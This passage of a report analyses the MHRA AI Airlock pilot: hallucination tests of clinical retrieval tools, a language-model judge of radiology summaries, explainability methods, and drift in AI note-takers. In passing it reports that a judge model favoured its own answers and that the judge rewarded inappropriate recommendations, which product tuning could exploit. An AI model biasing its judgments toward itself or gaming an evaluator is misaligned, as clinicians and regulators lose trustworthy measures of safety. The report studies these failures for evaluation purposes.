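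Similarly, candidates in the pilot conducted the virtual and hospital tests. The MHRA's team didn't see the products' technical files or the datasets, so it couldn't check whether the data would count as proper clinical evidence under the 2002 Regulations. Both rounds had independent evaluators, but they assessed how the programme worked rather than repeating the product tests.

The MHRA considered this appropriate because the pilot's purpose was to find problems with the rules rather than to decide whether products met them. That is a fair defence of some findings. For example, if a company can't tell from the guidance whether an update needs a new assessment, the guidance is unclear, however accurate the product is.

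That defence is weaker when a recommendation depends on how well something worked. The MHRA recommended that guidance should encourage developers to have models answer from retrieved documents, and it cited AutoMedica's test of its own product. A company testing its own product has an interest in a good result, and may choose easy questions or a weak comparison without meaning to. Before the MHRA relies on a result like this in formal guidance, someone with no stake in the product should repeat the test on data the company didn't choose.

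## Testing language models for false content and clear explanations

Three of the pilot's four products relied on large language models, and their makers tested them in early 2025. AutoMedica measured how often SmartGuideline gave doctors false answers, Philips used one model to grade another's output, and OncoFlow looked for ways to show cancer specialists why its software suggested a treatment. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the error rates are out of date. The methods matter more, because a company launching a clinical language model today still has to show that it rarely produces false content and that doctors can tell when it has.

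### How retrieval works

A language model with no documents in front of it answers from patterns in its training data. Those may be out of date or wrong, and the answer reads just as fluently either way. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model something to work from. In a typical system:

1. The developer splits trusted documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
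2. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The software gives the model the question and those passages, and instructs it to answer only from them.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the passages.

A GP might ask which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman with a urine infection. The search might return the very similar passage on women who aren't pregnant, and the model could then recommend the wrong drug even if it summarised that passage perfectly. Or the search might find the right passage, but the model might miscopy the dose. Retrieval doesn't rule out errors, but it makes them easier to check because the doctor can open the source.

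SmartGuideline uses AutoMedica's own version of RAG, which organises its sources as a network of linked information. The sources include NICE's clinical guidelines and part of the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard reference on medicines. If the tool can't find relevant information, it declines to answer.

### No hallucinations in 436 answers

AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Doctors received random questions based on NICE guidance or the BNF and put them to one of the two tools without knowing which. Reviewers checked every answer by hand. They recorded an omission when a tool gave no answer or stated that it lacked information it had.

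| Round | Tool | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| First | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Second | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Second | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The pilot report's figure of 413 SmartGuideline answers may be wrong. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, its account of a February 2025 workshop on hallucinations, gives 333 for the same round. Adding GPT-4o's 80 answers makes 413, so the pilot report may have used the combined total by mistake. If so, the first version failed to answer 10.5% of questions rather than 8.5%.

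The second version improved partly because AutoMedica had added drug information, which many of the questions needed. It was still sensitive to wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, for example, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

The tool produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, but a test of that size can't rule out a true rate below about 0.7%. At 0.7%, the chance of seeing none in 436 independent answers would be about 5%. This limit can be estimated with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. If doctors asked 10,000 questions a week, a rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 hallucinations a week. AutoMedica had planned a study large enough to tell a rate of 0% from 5%, which required only 203 answers per tool. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, it would have needed about 3,000 answers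 without a hallucination.

The 0.7% limit applies only to questions like those in the test. AutoMedica took its questions from the guidance that SmartGuideline searches, but a doctor may ask about a patient with three conditions that no single guideline covers together.

The difference between SmartGuideline and GPT-4o is also less dramatic than it looks. The MHRA classified 12 of the 23 hallucinations as "faithfulness" errors, meaning the information was broadly correct but the source material didn't support it. Eight involved the wrong guideline source and seven involved factual errors, with some answers in more than one group. A general-purpose model answering without access to a particular set of documents is bound to do badly on faithfulness to them. GPT-4o made seven factual errors and SmartGuideline made none, which is still decent evidence for SmartGuideline. If the two tools were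 equally prone to such errors, all seven would come from the same tool only about 1.6% of the time.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from RAG, because SmartGuideline differed from GPT-4o in its sources, its search method and its strict rules about when to refuse. To isolate the effect of retrieval, AutoMedica would have had to run the same model with and without it.

Doctors can still rate specialised tools above general ones. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool, and three general-purpose models. The physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent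 out the surveys, which could have favoured its tool, but the tool also ranked first on a set of questions from elsewhere.

### The risk of not answering

AutoMedica converted its results into risk scores under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Manufacturers often multiply a problem's likelihood score by its severity score, although the standard lets them choose the scales.

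AutoMedica scored GPT-4o's hallucinations 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, then multiplied the scores to get 9, or high risk. SmartGuideline had no hallucinations, so it scored 1 on both measures, while its omissions scored 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity. AutoMedica multiplied the higher likelihood score by the higher severity score to give SmartGuideline an overall score of 2, or low risk.

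This low total depends on giving omissions the lowest severity. According to the case study, a tool that provides no answer creates no clinical risk because it gives the doctor nothing to base a decision on. A refusal is safer than a confident wrong answer, because the doctor can see it and look elsewhere. But a doctor in a hurry may rely on memory or ask a general chatbot. Participants at the February workshop argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, especially when the clinician doesn't know it's missing.

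If omissions were rated moderately severe, with a score of 3, the second version of SmartGuideline would have a risk score of 6 instead of 2. The first version failed to answer questions more often than GPT-4o hallucinated in either round, so it would score at least 9, the same as GPT-4o. A 3 is probably too harsh for an open refusal, but AutoMedica should have justified its severity rating better, because this one debatable number can change the result from low to high risk.

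AutoMedica counted only missing answers as omissions, so its figures exclude a more dangerous type, in which an answer leaves out important information. If SmartGuideline recommended the right drug but left out a warning about kidney disease, AutoMedica's definitions counted that as neither a hallucination nor an omission, and the doctor would have had no sign that anything was missing. The study named a measure of accurate answers as its main test of effectiveness. That measure might have caught such cases, but the MHRA's report gives no result for it.

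AutoMedica also tested consistency by asking SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. The 10,000 answers scored 0.58 and 0.69 out of 1 on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of shared wording, and 94% and 97% on two measures of similar meaning. The wording therefore varied, but the meaning mostly seemed to stay the same. The MHRA described the outputs as "deterministic" in its summary, which is too strong, because a deterministic tool would have given identical answers each time it was asked the same question.

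High similarity scores are only modestly reassuring, because two answers that differ only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug would look almost identical on measures like these. AutoMedica also repeated each question in exactly the same words, although the leg ulcer example suggests that rewording was the tool's bigger weakness.

One way to avoid invented text is to stop the model from writing answers. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 646 questions about hospital and NICE guidelines. In the most successful method, the model picked the numbers of the relevant lines in a guideline, and ordinary software displayed those lines unchanged. This recovered up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, but the model could still pick the wrong lines or miss important ones. When the researchers asked for the smallest safe set of sentences instead,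 the answers became more precise but systematically left out information.

AutoMedica's first version also refused too often because of its strict rules against false content. The MHRA took this into account when it recommended encouraging RAG, and added that developers should check whether other errors, such as omissions, increase after they adjust a model.

### Artificial radiology reports

Philips's AutoImpression drafts the summary of a radiology report, which radiologists call an "impression". Testing the product properly requires a wide range of reports, including ones on uncommon findings, and these can be hard to get. Philips therefore had a language model write 4,000 artificial reports based on real ones from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from an American hospital. It instructed the model to keep each report's structure and type of scan but invent different findings.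 A second model then wrote impressions for both real and artificial reports.

Two radiologists from Philips's clinical team compared 20 of the artificial reports with the originals, and one reported being unable to tell which were real. The diagnoses also varied, as Philips had hoped, and some appeared only in the artificial reports.

A report can look real and still be medically odd. A model that invents findings at random might describe diseases that rarely occur together, and a summariser could do well on such reports but badly in a hospital. Philips hoped to automate most of the checking with a program called BioBERT, which measured how similar two reports were in clinical meaning. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the radiologists' ratings, which could easily be due to chance with just 20 reports.

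### One model marking another

Thousands of impressions are too many for radiologists to read, so Philips used a language model as a judge to score each one from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report's findings support the impression). Philips then had to find out how far it could trust the scores.

The best method was to plant errors. Staff took 20 original and 20 artificial reports and made five altered versions of each, one for each kind of error, 200 in all. The errors included swapping left for right, naming the wrong organ and changing "no fracture" to "fracture". A good judge should give the altered reports lower scores. Because the testers know where each error is, they can check the judge's scores without relying on an expert's opinion.

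Philips also made changes that the judge was supposed to ignore, such as small edits to individual letters. This check is useful because a judge that marked everything down would catch every planted error. However, some of these changes involved the organ or the side of the body, which were also on the list of serious errors, so it isn't always clear whether the judge should have ignored them.

The MHRA's report doesn't give the share of planted errors that the judge caught. It mentions only that the judge's methods needed refinement to better identify clinically significant errors.

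The report does give the results of a second check, in which two radiologists looked at 70 impressions and recorded whether they agreed with the judge's scores. That makes 140 verdicts for each criterion:

| Criterion | Agreed | Disagreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 105 | 35 | 75% |
| Clarity | 117 | 23 | 84% |
| Groundedness | 109 | 31 | 78% |
| Completeness | 91 | 49 | 65% |

Philips's judge agreed with experts about 75% of the time overall. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, found a median of 83% among the 13 that reported agreement with experts in this form. The tasks in those studies varied widely, so the comparison with Philips's judge is only rough.

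The 75% figure probably overstates the judge's reliability, because the radiologists were shown its scores, and it's easier to accept a 9 than to arrive at one independently. When they gave their own scores out of 10, one radiologist's agreement with the judge was only "fair", and the other's ranged from fair to good.

Some of the disagreement came from definitions. The judge treated missing information as a failure of groundedness, whereas the radiologists counted it under completeness. More seriously, the judge gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones, such as suggestions of surgery that a radiologist wouldn't normally make. A developer who tuned a product to score well with this judge could end up making it give unwanted advice.

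### When the human markers disagree

The radiologists didn't agree much with each other either. When they compared the 20 pairs of original and artificial reports, their scores showed no significant correlation except on how professional the language of the original reports was. That correlation was negative (−0.52), meaning that the higher one radiologist scored a report, the lower the other tended to score it. The MHRA suggested that there were too few reports or that the radiologists had too little training in the scoring system. One of them found the five-point scale hard to use and kept revisiting earlier scores.

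No judge can agree with both experts when they disagree, so 65% agreement might be close to what a third radiologist would achieve. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of language models followed the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did. For diagnosis scores, the correlation with the original panels was 0.68 for the models and 0.40 for the humans, although the humans rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the models.

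But a model used as a judge can agree with experts on most cases and still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the summary. If a model has learned a false fact about a drug, it may include it in a summary, and a similar model may then mark the summary as accurate. The MHRA calls this circularity. The MHRA also says that MIMIC-IV was part of the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model used in Philips's study, so that model may have already been trained on the reports on which the test was based.

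Newer models haven't solved the problem. Feng and colleagues had three newer models judge the same answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which tool was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. Combining the models into a panel gave a correlation of −0.07, which is no better than chance.

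A panel of model judges may work better if every member has to approve an answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 alone was more lenient than the stricter clinician on 17 of them. Requiring four different models to approve an answer roughly halved that number.

Philips tried to make its judge more reliable by running each evaluation ten times and measuring how much the scores varied. This checks whether the scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to human ratings.

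Completeness was the judge's weakest criterion at Philips, and models have struggled to assess it elsewhere too. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell complete from incomplete answers to patients' questions. Given one answer of each kind, the models would have ranked them correctly between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only about a quarter of cases. Stronger judges may do better, since the most capable model tested was GPT-5 Mini.

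*AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly recommends checking a judge against doctors separately for each criterion. Based on Philips's figures, a developer might let the judge screen for clarity but should keep people checking for completeness. The developer should also publish how many planted errors the judge catches, since that result doesn't depend on whether the doctors agree.

None of this shows whether AutoImpression is safe. The study concentrated on how to test its summaries, and Philips ran out of time to assess their clinical accuracy.

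### Rules against language models in cancer records

OncoFlow prepares cases for meetings where specialists decide how to treat cancer patients. One part of the software extracts facts from written medical reports, and another matches those facts to treatment guidelines. The company expected hand-written rules to be easier to explain and language models to perform better.

It tested this on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports about breast cancer patients at Barts Health, an NHS trust in London. It used 80% of the reports for training and 10% each for testing and validation. The plan was to compare fixed rules, a language model trained on clinical data, and a hybrid that used rules for simple facts such as dates and a model for the rest.

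The rules could pick out dates and numbers but performed poorly on facts that required connecting different parts of a report. The final language model set-up was up to 90% accurate. If that means 90% of individual facts were correct, and the errors are independent, a summary of ten facts would be entirely correct only about 35% of the time. Specialists would still need to check the summary against the original reports.

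OncoFlow combined a language model with RAG to match patients to treatments. The best version found the relevant NICE and European guidelines with 92% accuracy and matched drug treatment protocols with 100% accuracy. It still had a hallucination rate of 3.4%, although the MHRA's report doesn't state how many outputs that covers. Developers therefore can't expect RAG in general to achieve SmartGuideline's rate of zero. OncoFlow's system was most at risk when the guidelines had gaps, for example on rare tumours, so the company flagged uncertain outputs for a person to review.

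The test didn't settle whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the rules performed too badly to be a realistic alternative. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* on explainability, from a session in March 2025, lists, as one lesson of the agency's earlier work, that this trade-off is a myth. OncoFlow's results suggest that the claim doesn't hold for messy medical text, at least when the transparent option is a set of hand-written rules, though it may hold for a risk calculator with a dozen numerical inputs.

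### What SHAP and LIME show

OncoFlow used two tools, SHAP and LIME, to find out which facts influenced its models' output. LIME makes many small changes to an input, such as deleting words, and measures how the output changes. It then builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs similar to the original input.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a prize fairly among the members of a team. Suppose a model's score for recommending chemotherapy is 0.2 without information on the patient's lymph nodes or HER2 status (a marker on some breast cancers). Adding only the fact that the cancer has reached the lymph nodes raises the score to 0.5, adding only the fact that the tumour is HER2-positive raises it to 0.4, and adding both raises it to 0.9. The lymph nodes add 0.3 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, so SHAP credits them with the average, 0.4. HER2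 status adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it gets 0.3. The two credits add up to the total rise of 0.7.

In OncoFlow's tests, distant spread of the cancer and HER2 status had the most influence on data extraction. Lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size had the most influence on treatment suggestions. This is reassuring, because specialists would consider the same factors. A strong influence from the hospital's name would have indicated a problem.

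SHAP and LIME can show which facts influenced an answer, but not how the model used them. For example, SHAP could give tumour size a large credit whether the model applied the guideline's threshold correctly or used one that was a centimetre too high. The tools also work by removing or changing information, which can create cases unlike any real patient. Workshop participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. Another lesson from the MHRA's earlier work was that such methods often add a layer of interpretation without opening the "black box".

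OncoFlow also had its model write out the steps behind each answer, which the company found useful for tracing errors. However, a language model produces these steps in the same way as any other text, so they may sound plausible without reflecting how it reached the answer. A quotation from the guideline doesn't reveal the model's reasoning either, but it is more useful to a busy doctor, who can check whether the guideline recommends the treatment for this kind of patient.

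The company surveyed 16 clinicians about what they wanted. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and 15 valued seeing how much weight the model gave to each clinical feature. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without supporting reasons.

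These figures come from 16 people, so they are a rough guide at best, and they measure what clinicians like rather than what helps them. A detailed explanation could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. OncoFlow could test this by giving specialists a mix of right and wrong recommendations, half of them with explanations, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

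## Keeping a product within its intended purpose

A note-taking tool that invents a symptom creates a safety problem for the doctor, and it may also create a legal problem for the maker if such errors mean that the tool now influences diagnoses as well as recording them. Two phase two candidates, TORTUS AI with its note-taking tool and Numan with its weight-loss coach, worked on how to determine when a product goes beyond its intended purpose.

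### How to tell whether a product has crossed the line

A developer first has to decide whether its product is a medical device, a step regulators call qualification. If it is, the developer works out its risk class, a step called classification. Both steps depend on the product's intended purpose.

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance for makers of AI note-taking tools, applies this to nine invented products. Five aren't devices and four are. The main contrasts are:

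| Not a device | Device |
|---|---|
| Summarises what was said, for a clinician to check | Also offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
| A summariser sold as a way to save paperwork | The same summariser, sold as a guide to diagnosis and treatment |
| Drafts a letter from the consultation and the patient's record | Drafts a report and adds its own suggested diagnoses |
| Leaves the clinician to approve its notes | Saves its notes and orders tests without approval |

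The difference between clerical work and diagnosis can be small when a tool suggests clinical codes. If a doctor mentions diabetes, the tool can suggest the code for diabetes and remain clerical. If the conversation covers only thirst and weight loss and the tool suggests the same code, it is deducing a diagnosis, which the MHRA's example of a non-device rules out.

The class of a software medical device usually depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". It does if it provides a diagnosis by itself or decisive information for one, or if its maker claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. For products aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Devices that allow direct diagnosis are in class IIa, or in class IIb if they monitor vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. Most other software devices are in class I.

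The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider a product's status every time they change the product, because one new feature could mean the next version needs an Approved Body's certificate.

### Unsupported statements in TORTUS notes

TORTUS is a class I device whose stated purpose excludes replacing a clinician's decisions on diagnosis, prescriptions or treatment. TORTUS AI wanted to know how often its language model produced text that could influence those decisions, and whether two existing safeguards helped.

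One safeguard, the Shell, compares a draft note with the transcript and with anything the clinician typed. It removes or rewrites unsupported statements, then checks the rewritten text again. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types for instructions that go beyond note-taking, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis.

In a case study the MHRA published in July 2026, the company explains how it measured "drift" from the intended purpose. Software split each note into short pieces and picked out those that the transcript didn't support. The company then used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check whether each unsupported piece could lead to a new or different diagnosis, lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, or plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. If any piece met at least one of these criteria, the whole note counted as drifting.

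In one simulated case, the note stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which the transcript didn't support. GPT-5.2 flagged the statement because a doctor who believed it might be less likely to consider an asbestos-related lung disease.

TORTUS AI tested every combination of the two safeguards. Its results tables give a sample of 580 real consultations and 100 simulated ones.

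| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift | Average share of text flagged in real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |

In its programme report, the MHRA described the real-world result as a fall from 39% to 20% with guardrails active. The fall came from the Shell, which reduced the figure to 17% on its own. Adding the Context Guardrail brought no further improvement. The company's statistical analysis, which used the share of text flagged in each note, also found a clear effect for the Shell and none for the Context Guardrail (p = 0.36).

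The 30% in the table, which seems to contradict this, is probably a misprint. The company lists a standard deviation of 0.49 beside it. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure depends only on the percentage, and 0.49 fits about 40%. The Context Guardrail also had little input, since clinicians typed extra information in only 15% of consultations.

### What the precision figure measures

With both safeguards on, TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in a larger real-world sample of 1,745. This means that about one in 90 pieces of text in its notes had no support in the transcript or the clinician's typed information.

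The figure doesn't show whether a note is complete, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still have perfect precision. It also doesn't show whether the transcript is right. If the speech software gets a drug's name wrong and the note repeats the mistake, the text counts as supported.

A precision of 98.9% is consistent with drift in 20% of notes. If a note has 20 pieces and each has a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about 20% of notes will contain at least one unsupported piece.

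They fit together so well because they measure nearly the same thing. With both safeguards off, 3.0% of the text in real notes was unsupported and 2.9% counted as drift. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5.2 seems to have flagged almost every unsupported statement it saw. Most of the flags probably came from the catch-all third question. In the simulated test with both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes had drift related to diagnosis, 1% had drift related to prescriptions and 12% had some other kind. (The 12% can't be quite right, because only 10% of those notes had drift of any kind.)

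The study is therefore good evidence that the Shell reduces invented content, but much weaker evidence about how often a note-taking tool acts as a diagnostic one. TORTUS AI had hoped to build its measure from notes labelled by clinicians. It used a language model instead because time was short and the method could handle thousands of consultations.

The company concluded that drift could move its product into "Class IIa functional territory". The MHRA took a different view in its July guidance. It said that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, although makers must design their products to behave consistently with the stated one. The MHRA's view makes more sense. An invented work history is a fault for the maker to control, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is faulty but still a thermometer.

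The harder case is a maker that knows its tool often gives unrequested diagnoses and allows it to continue because doctors like them. TORTUS AI's case study distinguishes errors from outputs that a maker deliberately tolerates. A drift rate doesn't show which of the two is occurring, but a company that has measured the behaviour and done nothing about it will struggle to call it unintended.

### A weight-loss coach that reads blood tests

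Numan's coach, Nu, chats with patients on a weight-loss programme, some of whom take obesity drugs. At the workshop in February 2026, Numan described four versions:

1. Nu gives general advice on habits such as diet and exercise.
2. It also uses the patient's own data on sleep, activity, diet or weight.
3. It also explains blood test results that a clinician has reviewed.
4. It also remembers past conversations and results, and uses them to tailor its advice.

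Participants were fairly comfortable with general advice, although this depended on who received it. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, they saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice, but felt it could be medical advice for someone on obesity medication. Personalisation alone didn't settle whether advice was medical. Participants became less comfortable when Nu began to explain a particular patient's blood results.

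Memory raised a further difficulty. If Nu recalls a patient's iron level from March and compares it with July's, it could be personalising its advice or monitoring a disease. Only the monitoring is a medical purpose, but the software may be identical in both cases.

The MHRA concluded that several features, each low-risk alone, can together make people see a wellness product as a medical device. It advised makers to check each new feature and also to review all their features together from time to time. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the workshop is weak evidence for the MHRA's conclusion. Participants were already uneasy about blood tests in the third version, before Numan introduced memory, so at least one of the features wasn't low-risk alone. And since each version built on the one before, no participant considered a coach with memory but no blood tests. Numan would need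 to present that version too to find out how much the combination matters.

Technical problems also prevented Numan from demonstrating its prototype at the workshop, so participants judged descriptions of a product. They didn't agree on when explaining a result becomes medical interpretation. They also ran out of time to discuss Aegis, the software that checks Nu's messages, and whether building it into live conversations would change its legal status.

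### Low haemoglobin or anaemia?

Participants kept returning to one example. A product might tell a user that a blood value is low, or it might name the condition that the value suggests. Suppose a woman's haemoglobin is 105 grams per litre and the laboratory's normal range starts at 120. Nu could tell her any of these:

- Her haemoglobin is 105, which is below the normal range.
- She may have iron deficiency anaemia.
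- Her haemoglobin is low, so she should take an iron supplement.

The first repeats what the laboratory has already reported. On its own, it is close to the kind of reference information that the MHRA doesn't regard as having a medical purpose.

The second tentatively names a condition. Workshop participants thought "you may have this disease" was less likely than "you have this disease" to make a product a device, because it left the decision with the user. The MHRA's guidance is stricter when the user is a member of the public, because an indicative diagnosis may then count as direct diagnosis, so adding "may" probably wouldn't keep Nu out of class IIa.

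The advice to take iron doesn't mention a disease, but it could do the most harm. Low haemoglobin has causes other than a lack of iron, and a lack of iron can be a sign of bleeding from bowel cancer. A patient who takes the supplement and feels better may not see a doctor for months. Numan similarly said in its case study that a simple output becomes more medically significant once a recommendation accompanies it.

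Whether the MHRA treats a tool as a device also depends on who uses it. A doctor who can see the full blood count and knows the patient may learn little from the words "possible iron deficiency anaemia". But the MHRA still treats a tool as a device if it suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning and doctors are meant to rely on them.

Whether the output names a disease is a poor test of direct diagnosis. It is more useful to ask what the user is likely to do next, and whether anyone who knows more will check first. The MHRA took a similar view after phase two, recommending that new guidance consider how decisive and specific an output is, who receives it and how likely it is to influence care.

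### Why disclaimers fail

During the workshop's general session, participants treated verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "assess" as signs of a medical purpose, and disclaimers as signs of a non-medical one. When they discussed particular products, they relied much more on what the software did and how people would use it. The workshop was a day of discussion rather than an experiment, and participants might have changed their approach simply because they'd had longer to think. But wording was also less helpful for judging particular products, since "supports healthy habits" could describe any of Nu's four versions.

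The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer as proof that a product isn't a device if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Its invented product with the "insights" button is still a device, even though it carries a warning that the feature doesn't replace traditional diagnosis. A warning is also the weakest way to control a risk. The MHRA expects makers to design the risk out first, or add other protections if they can't, before they consider warnings.

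A more basic problem with language models is that a disclaimer on the label doesn't change what the model writes. TORTUS's purpose statement was the same with the Shell on or off, and only the Shell reduced the unsupported text. A disclaimer also does little to change how people read the output, since a patient invited to ask about her blood results will take the answer seriously whatever the disclaimer says.

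Technical limits work better, but workshop participants worried that a coach that refuses too many questions would drive people to general-purpose chatbots, which may have no such limits. They recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice, but the MHRA can't enforce that against a product with no medical purpose.

### Purpose statements that nobody checks

Members of the programme's expert committee pointed out that nobody checks the purpose statement of a class I device when its maker registers the device. A company whose tool suggests diagnoses could therefore describe it as administrative and avoid outside assessment, perhaps until a complaint or incident brought the tool to the MHRA's attention.

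The committee suggested publishing purpose statements alongside registrations, and the MHRA has listed this as something to consider. It would be an inexpensive improvement that let hospitals compare the official statement with the company's sales pitch. Competitors could do the same and would have a strong incentive to check, though nobody would be required to.

Workshop participants also worried that companies use class I registration as a mark of quality, when it only shows that the maker has declared its own product compliant. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about AI note-taking tools available to British clinicians, reports that clinicians lack support in verifying a product's regulatory status.

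For products that fall just outside medical device law, participants proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker would explain why its product isn't a medical device and how it stops the product from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce this, so companies with the weakest explanations could choose not to publish a statement.

### The case for a narrow definition

Solving these problems by treating any software that influences clinical decisions as a device would also cover a great deal of ordinary software. Doctors make decisions from letters typed in a word processor and from the minutes of meetings. The MHRA gives the example of a program that displays a medical textbook. A doctor may well use the book to diagnose a disease, but the program only reproduces it. TORTUS AI's third question, about whether text could plausibly affect decisions in any other way, would also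 cover a typing error in a hospital letter.

A wide definition would also hold software to a standard that people don't meet. Some members of the expert committee wanted automated transcription to be more than 99% accurate, but clinicians acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee this for their own transcription.

These are good reasons to keep the definition tied to purpose, but doing so means that two tools with the same model and error rate can be subject to very different duties. A tool that only summarises can invent an allergy as easily as one that suggests diagnoses. A narrow definition is safe only if someone other than the device regulator controls that risk, and in England that is mostly the NHS.

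### The current rules on AI note-taking tools

The July guidance settled that the most common product, a tool that only summarises consultations, isn't a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary before it enters the patient's record. The law firm Burges Salmon had noted that earlier MHRA guidance, on digital mental health products, treated software as a device if its summaries went into the record. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes the new guidance as a clarification rather than a change of approach. The legal test is indeed the same, but the MHRA now reaches the opposite conclusion about tools that only summarise.

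TORTUS's notes, letters and codes resemble the MHRA's examples of non-devices, so under the change a similar product launched today might not need to be registered. Its maker would then have no duty under device law to carry out the monitoring that TORTUS AI recommends in its study.

NHS rules fill part of this gap. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets safety requirements that apply whether or not a tool is a medical device. The supplier must document the product's clinical risks under the NHS standard DCB0129, and the organisation using it must document the risks in its own setting under a second standard, DCB0160. Suppliers must also build in safeguards that keep the generated text within its intended use. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that patients don't have to give explicit consent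 when a clinician uses such a tool for their own care, but organisations must be open about using it.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), a joint letter from the heads of digital at NHS England and the MHRA, says hospital boards should also have a process for reviewing any new function that might change a product's legal status. Their contracts should let them manage such changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. This is a useful second check on whether products drift from their intended purpose, because hospitals can see what a product does in practice, which the MHRA usually can't.

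NHS England's national registry of suppliers, which has run since January 2026, is a weaker part of the system. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It is also somewhat unclear who can join. The law firm Bird & Bird wrote that suppliers will generally need to register their products as medical devices, whereas NHS England asks for MHRA registration only "as applicable".

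The NHS rules also depend heavily on clinicians reading every note before they approve it, but clinicians may read less carefully as they come to trust the tool. On 6 August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, announced an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals. It is examining how the tools might harm patients and who is accountable for their safety, and expects to report in summer 2027.

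## Measuring the accuracy of AI pathology tests

Numan and TORTUS AI studied when a product goes beyond its intended purpose. The makers of PANProfiler Colorectal and Octopath, which both analyse slides of cancer tissue, instead had to work out how to prove that their products' results are right. This is hard because the results are usually compared with a laboratory test or a pathologist's opinion, which may itself be wrong.

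### How to judge a diagnostic test

The MHRA's account of its February 2026 workshop on AI-powered IVDs lists four things that a maker has to consider when it evaluates a test:

- scientific validity, or whether what the test looks for is linked to the patient's condition
- analytical performance, or how accurately and consistently the test detects it in a sample
- clinical performance, or how well the test works in a real clinical setting
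- the state of the art, or the best performance currently achievable.

The most familiar measures are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. To calculate either, a developer needs to know who has the condition, so it compares the test's results with a reference standard, which it treats as correct.

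Suppose a company compares its software with a laboratory test on 200 tumours:

| | Laboratory positive | Laboratory negative |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 36 | 8 |
| Software negative | 4 | 152 |

The software's results match 36 of the laboratory's 40 positives (90%) and 152 of its 160 negatives (95%). If the laboratory is always right, these percentages are also the software's sensitivity and specificity.

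But a better test might later show that six of the eight tumours in the top right cell really were positive. The software would then have found 42 of 46 positive tumours (91%), and the laboratory only 40 (87%). The software would be the more sensitive test, although the original comparison counted those six correct results as errors. The comparison can also overstate the software's sensitivity. If the software and the laboratory missed the same four positive tumours, the table would count them as agreement, and the software's true sensitivity would be 82%.

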